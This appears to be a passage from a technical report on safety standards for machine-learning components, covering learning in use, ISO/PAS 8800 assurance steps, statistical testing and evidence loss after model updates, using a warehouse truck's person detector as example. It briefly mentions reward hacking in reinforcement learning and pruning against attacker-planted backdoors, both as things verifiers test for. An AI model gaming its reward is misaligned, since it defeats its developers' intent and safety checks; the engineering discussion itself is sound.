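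The introduction to the Bureau of Indian Standards text explains that learning in use is restricted because a model that keeps learning gradually moves away from the behaviour the engineers tested, which undermines verification and validation. The model also may not improve where it matters, because common observations reinforce it and steer it away from rare but real cases.

Suppose the developers deliberately trained the truck's detector on many difficult poses, so that 2,000 of the 100,000 people in the training images are kneeling. Each night the truck adds 10,000 images of people from the day's work, of whom only five are kneeling. After 30 nights, the share of kneeling people has fallen from 2% to about 0.5%. If every image has the same weight in training, the training does less and less to correct the detector's errors on kneeling people, even though its average score on the day's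 images could still go up.

The nightly images also need labels. If the truck uses the detector's own output as the label, every person the detector missed is labeled as empty aisle, and the next version learns to miss them more confidently. The order of the images may also matter. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), a critique of TR 5469, cites research showing that the decisions of some networks depend on the order of their training data. Two trucks that recorded the same people on different days could therefore end up with different detectors.

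Learning by trial and error is also dangerous in itself, a problem that TR 5469 discusses as *safe exploration*. To learn this way how late it can brake, a truck would sometimes have to brake too late. According to TR 5469, a system that tries random settings while connected to a dangerous process poses an equal or greater risk.

Learning in use also reduces the experience a fleet gathers with any one model. With a frozen detector, all the trucks gather experience with the same model, at least between updates. If each truck learns separately, it has only its own 5,000 hours a year, spread over a detector that changes every night.

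These are good reasons, but freezing the detector does not protect it from drift. The clause on drift in TR 5469 recommends that systems ideally detect drift and adapt to it. Where retraining is not feasible, it suggests models that estimate correction factors during use. Another clause advises developers to consider learning systems "very carefully" before using them at levels A to C, whereas the footnote excludes them. A manufacturer could cite that clause to support a learning detector, and an assessor could cite the footnote to reject it. A cautious assessor would probably follow the footnote because it is more specific, but TR 5469 is only guidance and cannot settle the matter.

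The conflict matters most for bounded adaptation. Suppose the camera software has a single brightness correction, which it adjusts between 0.8 and 1.2 as the warehouse lamps age. On a strict reading, the footnote excludes this at level A1 if the adjustment counts as learning, and TR 5469 sets no minimum size for a change to count. Yet engineers could test the detector across the whole range before sale, so the correction would never leave the range they had tested. The reason for the rule hardly applies here, and it would make sense for assessors to accept such a correction. The argument gets weaker as the number of adjustable parameters grows, because there are more combinations to test. Eight parameters with ten settings each have 100 million combinations.

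A supplier's changes can fall entirely outside the restriction on learning in use. If another company retrains a remote model on its own servers, the model has learned only offline, even if a truck that relies on it makes different decisions the next morning.

### Ladkin's objection about feedback control

Ladkin's more basic objection is that the description of AI in TR 5469 does not fit *adaptive control*, one of the earliest safety-critical uses of neural networks. An adaptive controller adjusts its own behaviour while it steers a machine, as in NASA's experiments with damaged aircraft.

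The passage that Ladkin quotes describes AI as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that uses the model and some inputs to produce, for example, a prediction. Ladkin compares the model to an oracle that answers questions about its subject. Feedback control in a vehicle is instead a loop. Sensors measure the vehicle and its surroundings, a model turns the measurements into a description of the situation, and the controller sends commands to the engines or brakes. The vehicle's response changes what the sensors measure next. The controller never queries the model, and it produces commands rather than predictions. Ladkin thinks the quoted description of AI could accommodate the lack of queries as a special case, but considers the difference between predictions and commands irreconcilable.

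According to the quoted text, the algorithm is also like a software library, has no functional safety role of its own, and can be left largely to existing standards. In adaptive control, the algorithm's counterpart would have to be the controller, but the controller contains a neural network, and a wrong command from it can crash the vehicle. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address the safety of adaptive controllers.

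Much of this no longer applies to the published text, because Ladkin's quotations appear to come from a draft. In the Bureau of Indian Standards version, AI combines a model with its parameters. The parameters hold what the system has learned, and the model uses them to compute a result from the inputs. Safety depends on both the model and the parameters, and the text no longer includes the sentence that denied the algorithm a safety role. A neural controller fits this description well, since its weights are the parameters and it uses them to compute commands from sensor readings. Even the draft gave predictions only as an example of an output, as Ladkin acknowledges.

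TR 5469 notes that its three-stage diagram leaves out the feedback loops of AI systems that are closely tied to decisions or change the real-world situation. Such feedback limits testing on recorded data. Engineers can test the truck's detector on recorded images because its output for one frame doesn't change the next frame until the truck brakes. But if a network that steers the truck turns slightly too far, the next image comes from a position that the recording doesn't contain, and small errors can build up over several seconds. Engineers therefore have to test such a network together with a real or simulated vehicle.

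An adaptive controller also learns while it acts, whereas TR 5469 treats training and processing as separate stages. The footnotes exclude online learning at level A1, so the scheme arguably doesn't need to describe it, but an assessor then has no guidance when a manufacturer presents an adaptive controller.

Another reply is to keep the controller out of the safety function. TR 5469 covers conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. If the truck had an adaptive speed controller, a separate, conventional function could stop it by cutting the power. This works because a stationary truck is usually safe. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its protection would have to check the controller's commands before they reach the engines or control surfaces, which is where Ladkin would put it.

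This reply has a weakness even for the truck, because a controller that decides how fast the truck approaches people affects how often, and how urgently, the stop function has to act. By the same reasoning as for the route optimiser, the controller would be at level C and would not be allowed to learn in use. Hardly any controller that moves a machine among people could reach level D without strict outside limits on its speed and position. Ladkin's objection therefore remains serious for products that are meant to adapt, although the published wording has weakened it for controllers with frozen parameters.

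As an alternative, Ladkin suggests judging AI models by three properties. A model is *precise* if the questions in its domain have definite answers, *accurate* if its answers match the real world, and *traceable* if it can produce a chain of reasoning that justifies its answers. A person detector can be accurate in nearly all cases, even though "Is this a person?" is slightly vague for a half-hidden figure. An adaptive controller would have to be accurate for every input within its operating range. This requirement is clear, but Ladkin does not say how to express it as a risk, as a SIL assessment requires.

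### The third edition of IEC 61508

TR 5469 is only guidance, but its technology classes are set to enter the third edition of IEC 61508, a standard that manufacturers can claim to meet. The 2010 edition mentions AI only in its entry on fault correction. The 2025 draft of the new edition's Part 4, which contains the vocabulary, adds definitions of "software technology classes".

The scope sentence in IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1 covers class I software without further conditions, and class II software in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not mention class III, so such software is presumably outside the standard. However, a note allows manufacturers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs software of any class. A chip maker could therefore offer a processor for SIL 3 applications that runs a class III network, and a buyer would have to know that the SIL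 applies only to the processor.

IEC's draft of Part 3, on software, had a different scope. A garbled sentence listed classes I, II and III together, with no condition on class II. Taken literally, it would apply the software requirements even to networks for which TR 5469 identifies no adequate methods.

This seems more likely to be an editing mistake than a deliberate extension. Part 1 cites definitions 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 in Part 4, while Part 3 cites 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. In the contents of the Part 4 draft, 3.2.17 is a term about checking software tools. The committee had apparently not yet aligned the parts.

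IEC's summary of the 2026 text of Part 1, on which voting closed in November, still lists a clarification of AI by software technology class among the main changes to the scope. It also indicates that, of the topics added to the scope, only human factors and security get new requirements, which apply to the hazard analysis, while the others get references to outside guidance. The AI-specific requirements will therefore have to come mainly from TS 22440.

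Missing requirements in TS 22440 could delay manufacturers of class II components. The Part 1 draft lets a manufacturer regard the target failure rate as achieved once it has met all the requirements. A manufacturer couldn't do this for a class II component, such as a truck's detector, while some of them were missing. ISO and IEC were still taking comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples of application, until 11 April 2026. If the new IEC 61508 appears in early 2027, as The 61508 Association expects, it may refer to an incomplete specification.

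The rule on learning may not carry over in full either, because in TR 5469 it depends on the usage levels, and the draft scopes use the technology classes but not those levels. Part 1 mentions TR 5469 only in a note, as a source of further details. An assessor who wants to refuse nightly retraining under the new edition might have to rely on TS 22440 or on the standard's general requirements for changing software after an assessment.

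### Scope limits in aviation, railways and machinery

Aviation guidance restricts learning in use more strictly than TR 5469 does. The 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers models that are frozen when the agency approves them and excludes online learning, even for uses unrelated to safety. SAE International and EUROCAE, two industry standards bodies, have followed the same approach in drafting their joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which concentrates on models trained offline. This approach suits aviation because a certificate covers a defined design, and changes to that design need approval.

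Leaving something out of a guidance document does not ban it. A company that wanted to certify a learning flight controller could still approach EASA, but it would have to propose its own way of showing that the controller is safe. The cost and uncertainty of doing so may well discourage companies as much as a ban would.

The scope of EN 50716, the European railway software standard that replaced EN 50128 in 2023, neither excludes nor permits learning in use. A manufacturer would therefore have to follow the ordinary rules for software maintenance, which require an impact analysis and renewed verification for every change. A signalling component that changed its own parameters every night could hardly meet those rules.

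The machinery report ISO/TR 22100-5, published in 2021, is more permissive about learning in use. It explains how to include machine learning in a machine's risk assessment, provided that the designers have confined the AI to specified limits. It does not apply to AI that can go beyond those limits with unpredictable effects, so it can cover bounded adaptation but generally not open-ended learning. It also excludes safety-related sensors and other safety-related parts of control systems, which the EU's Machinery Regulation addresses separately, so it does not apply to the truck's detector.

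It could apply to the route optimiser. If a fixed map limited the optimiser to certain aisles, the manufacturer could let it learn from daily traffic and assess the result under ISO/TR 22100-5. TR 5469 would still exclude the learning as long as the optimiser could change how often people cross the truck's path. A manufacturer following both documents would have to show that even the worst permitted route leaves the stop function within its SIL 2 limit, and persuade its assessor that this is enough for level D.

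## Evidence about training data and trained models

A frozen detector avoids the problems of learning in use, but the manufacturer still has to show that it detects people well enough. If the detector misses a worker kneeling to tie a shoe, the truck drives on. A search for faults would find nothing to repair, because the camera, computer and brakes all work and the software has no bugs.

### Hazards without faults

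ISO 26262 assumes that a function is safe as long as it works as intended. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) attributes the remaining danger to *functional insufficiencies*, which are either gaps in the specification or limits to performance. An insufficiency does no harm until a *triggering condition* activates it. In the truck, the insufficiency is the detector's weakness with unusual postures, the triggering condition is the kneeling worker, and the hazardous behaviour is that the truck keeps driving. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on other factors, such as whether the worker hears the truck.

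The manufacturer can therefore reduce the insufficiency by training the detector on more examples of kneeling people, or make the triggering condition rarer by asking the customer to put a bench outside the aisles where people can tie their shoes.

Some accidents happen only when two triggering conditions occur together. In ISO's example, a motorway assistant steers wrongly under one condition, and the driver-monitoring camera fails to detect inattention under another. Together, they endanger an inattentive driver. Separate tests of the two systems could find both weaknesses without showing how often they coincide. Low sun, for example, might well dazzle both the assistant's camera and the driver-monitoring camera.

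ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can test the known hazardous scenarios directly, then change the function or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. They have to search for the unknown hazardous ones, for example with long test drives or varied simulations, and estimate the risk from those they have not found. The limit for that risk can be a number derived from traffic statistics, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre. New scenarios also keep appearing, for example when a warehouse changes its staff's work clothing.

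A low integrity level does not exempt a component from this work. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a hands-off driving system that misidentifies an ordinary road beside a motorway as the motorway and prompts the driver to let go of the wheel. Under ISO 26262, they rate the event S2, E2 and C2, which requires no ASIL. Under ISO 21448, the developers still have to assess the remaining risk, because both severity and controllability are above zero.

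### The steps of ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448 has no lifecycle for data and training. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, adds one. According to its introduction, AI varies too much for one set of detailed requirements to suit every use, so each project has to build its own argument that its AI is safe. ISO/PAS 8800 applies once hazard analysis, which is still done under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, has produced the AI system's safety requirements.

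In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) works through most of the steps using the example of a camera network that detects stop signs for a self-driving vehicle.

| Step | What it produces | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Input space | A definition of the scenes and data the model must handle | Road and weather conditions; image size and resolution |
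| AI safety requirements | Measurable limits and a list of known weaknesses | Correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres |
| Data requirements | A data specification and checked datasets | Images for every viable combination of weather, light and damage |
| Model design | An architecture, a trained model and a development log | A standard object detector, retrained for road signs |
| Safety analysis | Causes of errors, with countermeasures | Not worked through |
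| Verification and validation | Test reports for the model and the complete system | Verification only, including a test with simulated haze |
| Assurance argument | A structured claim of safety, linked to evidence | Five fragments, built up step by step |
| Measures after deployment | Field data, risk evaluations and a re-evaluated argument | Not worked through |

The input space covers both the outside world and the format of the data. A replacement camera can therefore produce data outside the input space of the truck's detector even if the warehouse stays the same.

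To set the requirements, the developers start from the number of stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles and convert it into a limit per frame. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers the last 80 metres in just under six seconds, so a camera taking ten frames a second captures about 58 images of the sign. A 95% recognition rate could mean that the network misses about three images of each sign, which would hardly matter, or that it recognises 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and misses the other sign completely. The requirement must therefore also limit how many frames in a row the network may miss, for the same reason that Kurzidem and colleagues could not treat nine frames as independent.

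The requirement on false detections is unclear. Where there is no sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This presumably means at least 99% of such frames must be free of false detections. At ten frames a second, that allows six false detections a minute, which the software that tracks objects from frame to frame would have to filter out.

Requirements derived in different ways can also set inconsistent limits. For the system that decides whether a car is on a motorway, Abbaspour and colleagues require at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. They also require five classifications per second, which makes 180,000 in ten hours. The 99% requirement would allow 1,800 of these to be wrong, so it adds nothing to the stricter limit of one.

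Hawkins sets requirements for the data's relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. The developers need images for every viable combination of four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which makes up to 1,728 combinations. The dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes of sign, so an even spread would leave less than one image per class and combination. Some combinations are impossible and the developers fill some gaps with synthetic images, but many conditions would still have very few examples.

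The images also come from Germany, although the vehicle is meant for British roads. Removing the signs that do not exist in Britain meets the wording of the relevance requirement, but the dataset still lacks British signs that do not exist in Germany.

The developers then train many candidate models, starting from a network that had already worked in an autonomous truck. They compare the candidates by *mean average precision*, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed signs, false detections and the accuracy of the box drawn around each sign. A candidate must score at least 0.90. Because fewer false detections can offset missed signs in the score, the developers also have to show that 0.90 is high enough to meet each of the separate safety requirements. Among the candidates that pass, they choose the one with the best compromise between missed signs and false detections, and record their reasons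 in the log.

Safety analysis looks for the causes of errors and suggests countermeasures. UL, a safety certification company, gives the example of an animal that is missing from the training data because the specification did not mention it. When the animal appears on the road, it is the triggering condition, but the root cause is the omission from the specification, so collecting more images to the same specification would not solve the problem.

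People who took no part in the development put together a separate set of images for verification. The images include extreme conditions and combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. In the haze test, the chosen model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. For higher settings, the developers can improve the training data or ask the vehicle's designers to rule out driving in denser fog. Because the haze is simulated, someone also has to find out how dense real fog is at the equivalent of 0.5.

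The assurance argument links these results to the claim that the network meets its safety requirements. Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026), a software supplier's guide, notes that the lifecycle begins with this argument. Developers who start it early can notice missing evidence, such as images of British signs, before they pay for training.

### AMLAS and reinforcement learning

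Hawkins's example resembles AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021. Each of the six stages in AMLAS produces evidence and a part of the safety argument. If developers find during a stage that they cannot meet a requirement, they return to an earlier stage.

The York researchers designed AMLAS for supervised learning, in which the training examples come with correct answers. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, usually in a simulator. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the six AMLAS stages to this method to produce AMLAS-RL.

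| Stage | Main output in AMLAS | Change in AMLAS-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Safety scoping | Safety requirements for the component | None |
| Safety requirements | Requirements that model developers can use | They cover sequences of actions and overlap with those for the whole system |
| Data management | Data requirements and datasets | Plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the datasets |
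| Model learning | Trained model, development log, internal test results | The log also records the reward function |
| Model verification | Independent test results | Tests follow the verification plan and look for misuse of the reward |
| Model deployment | Integration tests and a log of erroneous behaviour | The log covers sequences of states |

Since a learned controller's actions affect its next inputs, developers have to evaluate whole journeys instead of individual actions. They also have to watch for *reward hacking*, in which the program earns a high reward through behaviour nobody wanted. For example, a delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse and damage its load.

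Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its goal before its energy ran out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. The development team ran 1,000 random missions. A separate verification team ran 500 more, and then 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle.

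| Measure | Limit | Development team | Verification, random starts | Verification, starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle failed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle, so the developers had to return to the data management stage under the method. Random missions had not revealed the problem, which is a good argument for targeted tests by a separate team. The passes are also less convincing than they look, because the requirement is that every mission stay below 20 time steps, and an average of 15.9 does not show that.

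The verification team also checked a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle and got results similar to those from the random missions. The published formulas swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as written they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported figures suggest that the team ran the correct check, but an assessor would have to confirm this with the team.

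AMLAS-RL applies only to systems that finish learning before verification begins. Developers can use it to argue that a truck is safe if the truck learned to steer by trial and error in a simulator, but not if it keeps learning that way in a customer's warehouse.

### A battery estimator with faulty inputs

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together to a neural network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may keep charging a full battery, which can overheat and release gas.

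In one design, a neural network estimates a battery's charge from voltage, current and temperature. A simpler component without AI uses voltage and temperature to block estimates that could lead to overheating. Engineers can develop this simpler component to a high integrity level with ordinary methods. The network still has its own safety requirements unless the simpler component can catch all of the network's dangerous failures.

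Skoglund and colleagues found these requirements by starting from the sensor failures listed in ISO 26262, such as out-of-range, shifted, stuck or oscillating values. They assigned three tasks to the AI side: detecting anomalies during operation, comparing the network's output with expected results for test patterns, and responding safely to inputs outside the valid range. They also asked whether the training data were good enough and would remain valid over time, which is especially relevant for an ageing battery.

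Skoglund and colleagues tested how damaged inputs affect an existing network, trained on six discharge cycles, by fixing a single bit of one input at 0 or 1. They repeated this for 62 of the 64 bits in each of the three inputs and compared the estimates with those from undamaged data. Faults in the bits that determine the size of a number caused by far the largest errors. Voltage faults affected the estimates most and temperature faults least, even though bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data most. Engineers therefore cannot predict the effect on the estimate from the size of the input error alone.

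Some of these faults are easy to catch. The software scales all inputs to between 0 and 1, so a range check would reject a stuck bit that turns 0.8 into 1.6. But another stuck bit turns 0.8 into 0.2, which looks like a normal reading, and the car would need to compare it with earlier readings or another sensor to detect the fault.

The results show that the network is sensitive to stuck bits, but not whether it is safe enough, and Skoglund and colleagues set no limit for acceptable error. They measured how large the errors were but not whether the estimates were too high or too low. Only estimates that are too low lead to overcharging, the hazard they consider most severe. The data also come from discharging, while overcharging happens during charging. They left testing the protective component to future work.

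### ISO/PAS 8800 with frequent releases

Many software teams use *continuous integration and delivery*, in which they merge small changes often, test each one automatically, and keep the software ready for release. In *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) investigated whether ISO/PAS 8800 fits this way of working. They interviewed 12 engineers, researchers and managers about their problems, then asked six other specialists to assess proposed remedies.

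Several of the first group knew ISO/PAS 8800, but their companies largely lacked a formal process for following it. They described problems throughout development. Teams often programmed first and wrote the requirements or the hazard analysis afterwards. Cars came in too many hardware variants to test them all. One participant said that nobody could produce a proper safety case for thousands of updates, and that "nobody does that" even though everybody claims to comply with ISO 26262. Most of this experience concerned ISO 26262, because few companies had used ISO/PAS 8800. Problems with data and retraining could be worse, since a late change to the data can mean collecting images and testing the model again.

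Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld recommend fewer hardware variants, compliance checks at fixed points in each development cycle, and active support from senior management. They also mapped five clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 onto the development cycle and rated how far AI tools could automate each. They rated data work and verification highest and deriving safety requirements lowest. The specialists wanted a person involved in every clause, mainly because an AI tool cannot take legal responsibility.

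These ratings seem sensible for the truck's monthly updates. A program can count the kneeling people in the new images and repeat the haze tests overnight, but a person has to decide whether a new kind of forklift calls for a new requirement. However, nobody has yet tried the maps in a working development pipeline. The maps also leave out the clause on operation, which is a significant gap for a company with frequent releases because field data should help it decide when to retrain.

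### Which evidence survives an update

ISO/PAS 8800 requires traceability between safety requirements and data requirements. This traceability helps limit the work needed after a change. The table shows how the specification's steps apply to three changes to the warehouse truck.

| Evidence | Detector retrained on new images | Same detector compiled for a new chip | Same detector used in a cold store |
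|---|---|---|---|
| Input space | Keep if the conditions are the same | Keep | Redefine |
| AI safety requirements | Keep if the task is the same | Keep | Review |
| Data specification | Keep, unless the images show new conditions | Keep | Extend |
| Training images and labels | Keep the old ones, check the new ones | Keep | Collect new ones |
| Trained parameters | Replace | Keep the original; the compiled copy may differ | Keep if the detector passes new tests |
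| Accuracy and robustness results | Repeat | Repeat on the new chip | Repeat with cold-store images |
| Response time on the chip | Measure again | Measure again | Check at low temperature |
| Assurance argument | Revise | Revise | Revise |

The data specification carries over best when the detector is retrained, because it describes what the detector has to handle, regardless of its parameters. A rule such as "at least 500 kneeling people in each lighting condition" still applies to the retrained detector, but the manufacturer has to check that the new dataset follows it.

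Robustness results are much less likely to remain valid after retraining. The haze limit of 0.5 in Hawkins's example applies to only one of the many candidate models produced by the same development process. A retrained version could fail at 0.4 even if its average score has improved. The test procedure and simulated images can be reused, so repeating the test may take only hours of computing time. The verification images are useful only while developers keep them out of the training data.

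Compilation can invalidate results even when nobody retrains the model. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to identify differences between the development environment and the computer in the vehicle, and to evaluate their effect on the safety requirements. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) point out in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* that optimisations such as pruning, which removes parts of a network to save computing power, typically reduce accuracy or robustness. The battery experiment changed bits in 64-bit numbers, so it would also need repeating if the car's controller stored its inputs as 8-bit integers, because the same bit faults would have different effects.

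The truck's manufacturer can avoid some duplicate work by running its main tests on the compiled detector. It can use the uncompiled version for early experiments and diagnosing failures. If it sells trucks with two different chips, it needs two sets of results every month.

### After deployment

Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 requires companies to plan safety work for after release. According to ISO, this work includes periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument, collecting field data and evaluating risks found in the field. If these risks call for a new model, the steps are retraining, revalidation, renewed approval and redeployment. Ansys says the purpose is to find unexpected behaviour and to recognise early when operating conditions change, for instance through drift.

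The truck's bumper would be a good source of field data. Each time it touches a person, the manufacturer can check the recorded images to see whether the detector missed that person. These contacts would reveal only some of the misses, because the bumper records nothing when a person the detector missed steps aside.

The scope, introduction and Clause 14 headings of ISO/PAS 8800 do not mention learning inside the vehicle. ISO also chose not to use the usage levels on which TR 5469 bases its restriction of online learning. The specification therefore has no equally explicit exclusion. However, Abbaspour and colleagues explain that a modified AI system needs a new approval before it returns to operation. Clause 14 thus suits a manufacturer that learns from field data and sends out tested updates, but in practice it rules out open-ended learning on board.

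Bounded adaptation, such as the truck's brightness correction, is less clear because assessors may disagree on whether a new setting within an approved range modifies the AI system. ISO has marked the 2024 edition for revision, which could settle the question.

The specification only partly covers supplier changes. According to ISO, it covers how the vehicle interacts with AI outside it, but not how that AI is developed. A carmaker that relies on a remote model therefore has to consider how wrong answers could affect the vehicle. Whether the supplier tests each new version just as carefully depends on other standards or the contract.

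## What testing can show, and what an update does to the result

The truck fleet also produces evidence by operating. If the detector has gone a long time without missing anyone, dangerous misses are probably rare. A short calculation shows how rare they are and how much of this evidence the manufacturer loses with every new version.

### The zero-failure bound

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This probability is 5% when λ = −ln(0.05)/T, or about 3/T, and lower at any higher rate. If T hours of testing produce no dangerous failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is therefore about 3/T.

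The truck's stop function may fail dangerously at most once in a million hours, the limit for SIL 2. Showing this takes about 3 million hours without a failure. The fleet logs 2.5 million hours a year, so it would have to run one version for more than 14 months. If the version changes every month, each one gathers only about 208,000 hours. Even with no failures, that can only show a rate below about 1.4 failures per 100,000 hours, which is about 14 times the SIL 2 limit. Testing the detector against its share of the limit, 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, would take 7.5 million hours without a failure, or three years. A single failure raises the hours needed by more than half, because the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7.

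The RAND Corporation made this kind of calculation famous in 2016. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) recount in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving car would therefore have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse.

### What the bound assumes

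The formula requires failures to be independent, but the detector's misses may cluster. If workers kneel mainly during the annual stocktaking, eleven months without a miss are weak evidence about the twelfth. Salako and Zhao (2022) warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. In a numerical example in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) allowed for some doubt about independence. The confidence they could justify first rose with the length of the failure-free run and then fell towards zero, because a very long run may be a long stretch of easy conditions.

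The test hours must also represent later use, which the Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 lists as a key assumption of statistical evaluation. Suppose four people an hour enter the truck's path, and one in 1,000 of them is kneeling. If the detector misses one standing person in ten million and one kneeling person in 10,000, its rate of dangerous misses is about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. In a warehouse with low shelves, where one person in 100 is kneeling, the same detector's rate is about 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

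*CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating a failure probability for each situation instead of one global rate. The manufacturer could then recalculate the total for the new warehouse, but it would need enough data on each situation. In a month, the fleet encounters about 830 kneeling people. Even if the detector misses none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate is one in 280, far above the assumed one in 10,000.

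Testing also counts only the failures that are detected. If nine out of ten missed people step aside, the bumper registers only a tenth of the misses. A month without bumper contact then supports an upper limit no lower than 1.4 misses per 10,000 hours.

Finally, the system must stay the same while the test hours accumulate. If the detector is updated every month, twelve versions together log the year's 2.5 million hours. A year without failures is then evidence only about the average of those versions, eleven of which are no longer in use.

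### A disputed target

Engineers disagree about whether a hardware failure target makes sense for a trained model. The usual view is that the model's errors are systematic, and that developers should prevent or remove them instead of accepting a certain rate of them.

Braband and Schäbe, who propose such a budget, think statistically predictable behaviour is enough, and they include the uncertainty of the estimate in the budget. In their example, a SIL 1 function may fail in 10% of the cases where it has to act. Hardware gets 5 of these percentage points. The AI gets the other 5, with 2.5 for its errors and 2.5 for the chance that the estimates of those errors are wrong. They doubt that operating experience alone can show that a system meets the targets, because SIL 4 would require 300 million failure-free hours, which are hard to accumulate, so an assessor would still have to analyse the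 model.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text accepts statistical results as part of the justification for class II and III components, but notes that they give no hard upper bound on the error rate. This seems sensible. An error rate can show that a detector is far too weak, but a known problem detecting kneeling workers should not be excused because the overall rate is within the allowed limit.

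### Updates that break what used to work

Starting the count again is justified because even a better version usually gets some things wrong that the old one got right. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trained an image classifier on half of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They then replaced it with a larger network trained on all the categories. On the original categories, the error rate fell from 25.55% to 22.32%. Yet the new network got 6.14% of the test images wrong that the old one had got right, errors known as *negative flips*. The overall error rate fell only because the new network also got about 9.4% of the images right that the old one had got wrong.

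If the new network's errors had been unrelated to the old one's, about 16.6% of the images would have flipped from right to wrong. The actual number of flips was 37% of that. If a truck's new detector missed 80 people out of 10,000 and the old one missed 100, the same proportion would mean that the new detector missed about 29 people the old one had detected.

Ricci and colleagues reduced the losses to 3.49% by training the new network to preserve the old one's correct answers. Their experiment was a hard case because they added hundreds of categories and trained every network from scratch, so a detector whose task hasn't changed may lose fewer correct answers. But *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips in language models when the average improvement was small, and monthly updates tend to bring small improvements.

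The manufacturer could continue training last month's detector instead of starting from scratch. But networks that learn new material often get worse at what they learned before, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. *H2C* (2025) measured this in a network that predicts where other road users will go. After the network learned two more sets of traffic data, its miss rate on the first set rose from about 22% to 50.4%. Forgetting can also affect abilities that nobody meant to change. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training general vision-language models on driving data erodes the broader knowledge that developers chose them for, and introduces a benchmark of 180,000 scenes to measure the loss.

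Products that learn in use have the same problem, but no test team to notice it. *KROMA* (2026) compared methods for adapting a car's object detector over three passes through nine driving conditions. With three earlier methods, the detector's precision fell by 0.3 to 17.5 percentage points between the second and third passes. The method with the smallest loss also learned the least, and finished at 44% precision, compared with 56% for the method with the largest loss.

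Forgetting is harder to prevent on small computers because they have little memory for old examples. *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (2026) reports a crop-inspection experiment in which plain training on the device left the model unable to predict reliably, although two other methods largely avoided this. *Hypnos* (2026) describes a compromise in which a device learns a little during use and consolidates the new knowledge while charging.

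The test images therefore have to include old conditions as well as this month's. A detector trained through the summer might become worse at detecting people in winter coats, and a test on August images would not reveal it.

### The compressed copy

Compression can cause negative flips too. The Bureau of Indian Standards text treats compression as a modification that calls for an analysis of possible performance losses, but gives no figures for their size.

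The manufacturer can measure the effect of rounding by running the original and the compressed copy on the same recordings, without labelling any new images. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.50 and no score changes by more than 0.02. The compressed copy can then miss a person the original detected only if the original's score was between 0.50 and 0.52. If 40 of the 10,000 people in the test images fall in that range, the compressed copy can lose at most 40 detections, and testers can look at each one. But the 0.02 limit holds only for the images tested, and the score could change more on an unusual image.

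Pruning calls for more caution. One approach in the Bureau of Indian Standards text removes the parts of a network that respond least to normal inputs, to guard against hidden behaviour planted by an attacker. But a part that rarely responds might also be the one that recognises kneeling people. Another technique, *distillation*, trains a smaller network on the outputs of the larger one. Because this produces a new model, the manufacturer should test it as one.

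### Carrying evidence to the next version

Manufacturers have several ways to avoid starting from nothing after an update. Each depends on a premise that can fail.

| Method | Premise | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Bayesian inference | The assessor has good reasons to think the new version is no worse | The confidence is a guess, or the update breaks rare cases |
| Replay of recorded data | The recordings contain the dangerous cases, and the product's reaction would not have changed them | Rare cases are missing, or the new version moves the product differently |
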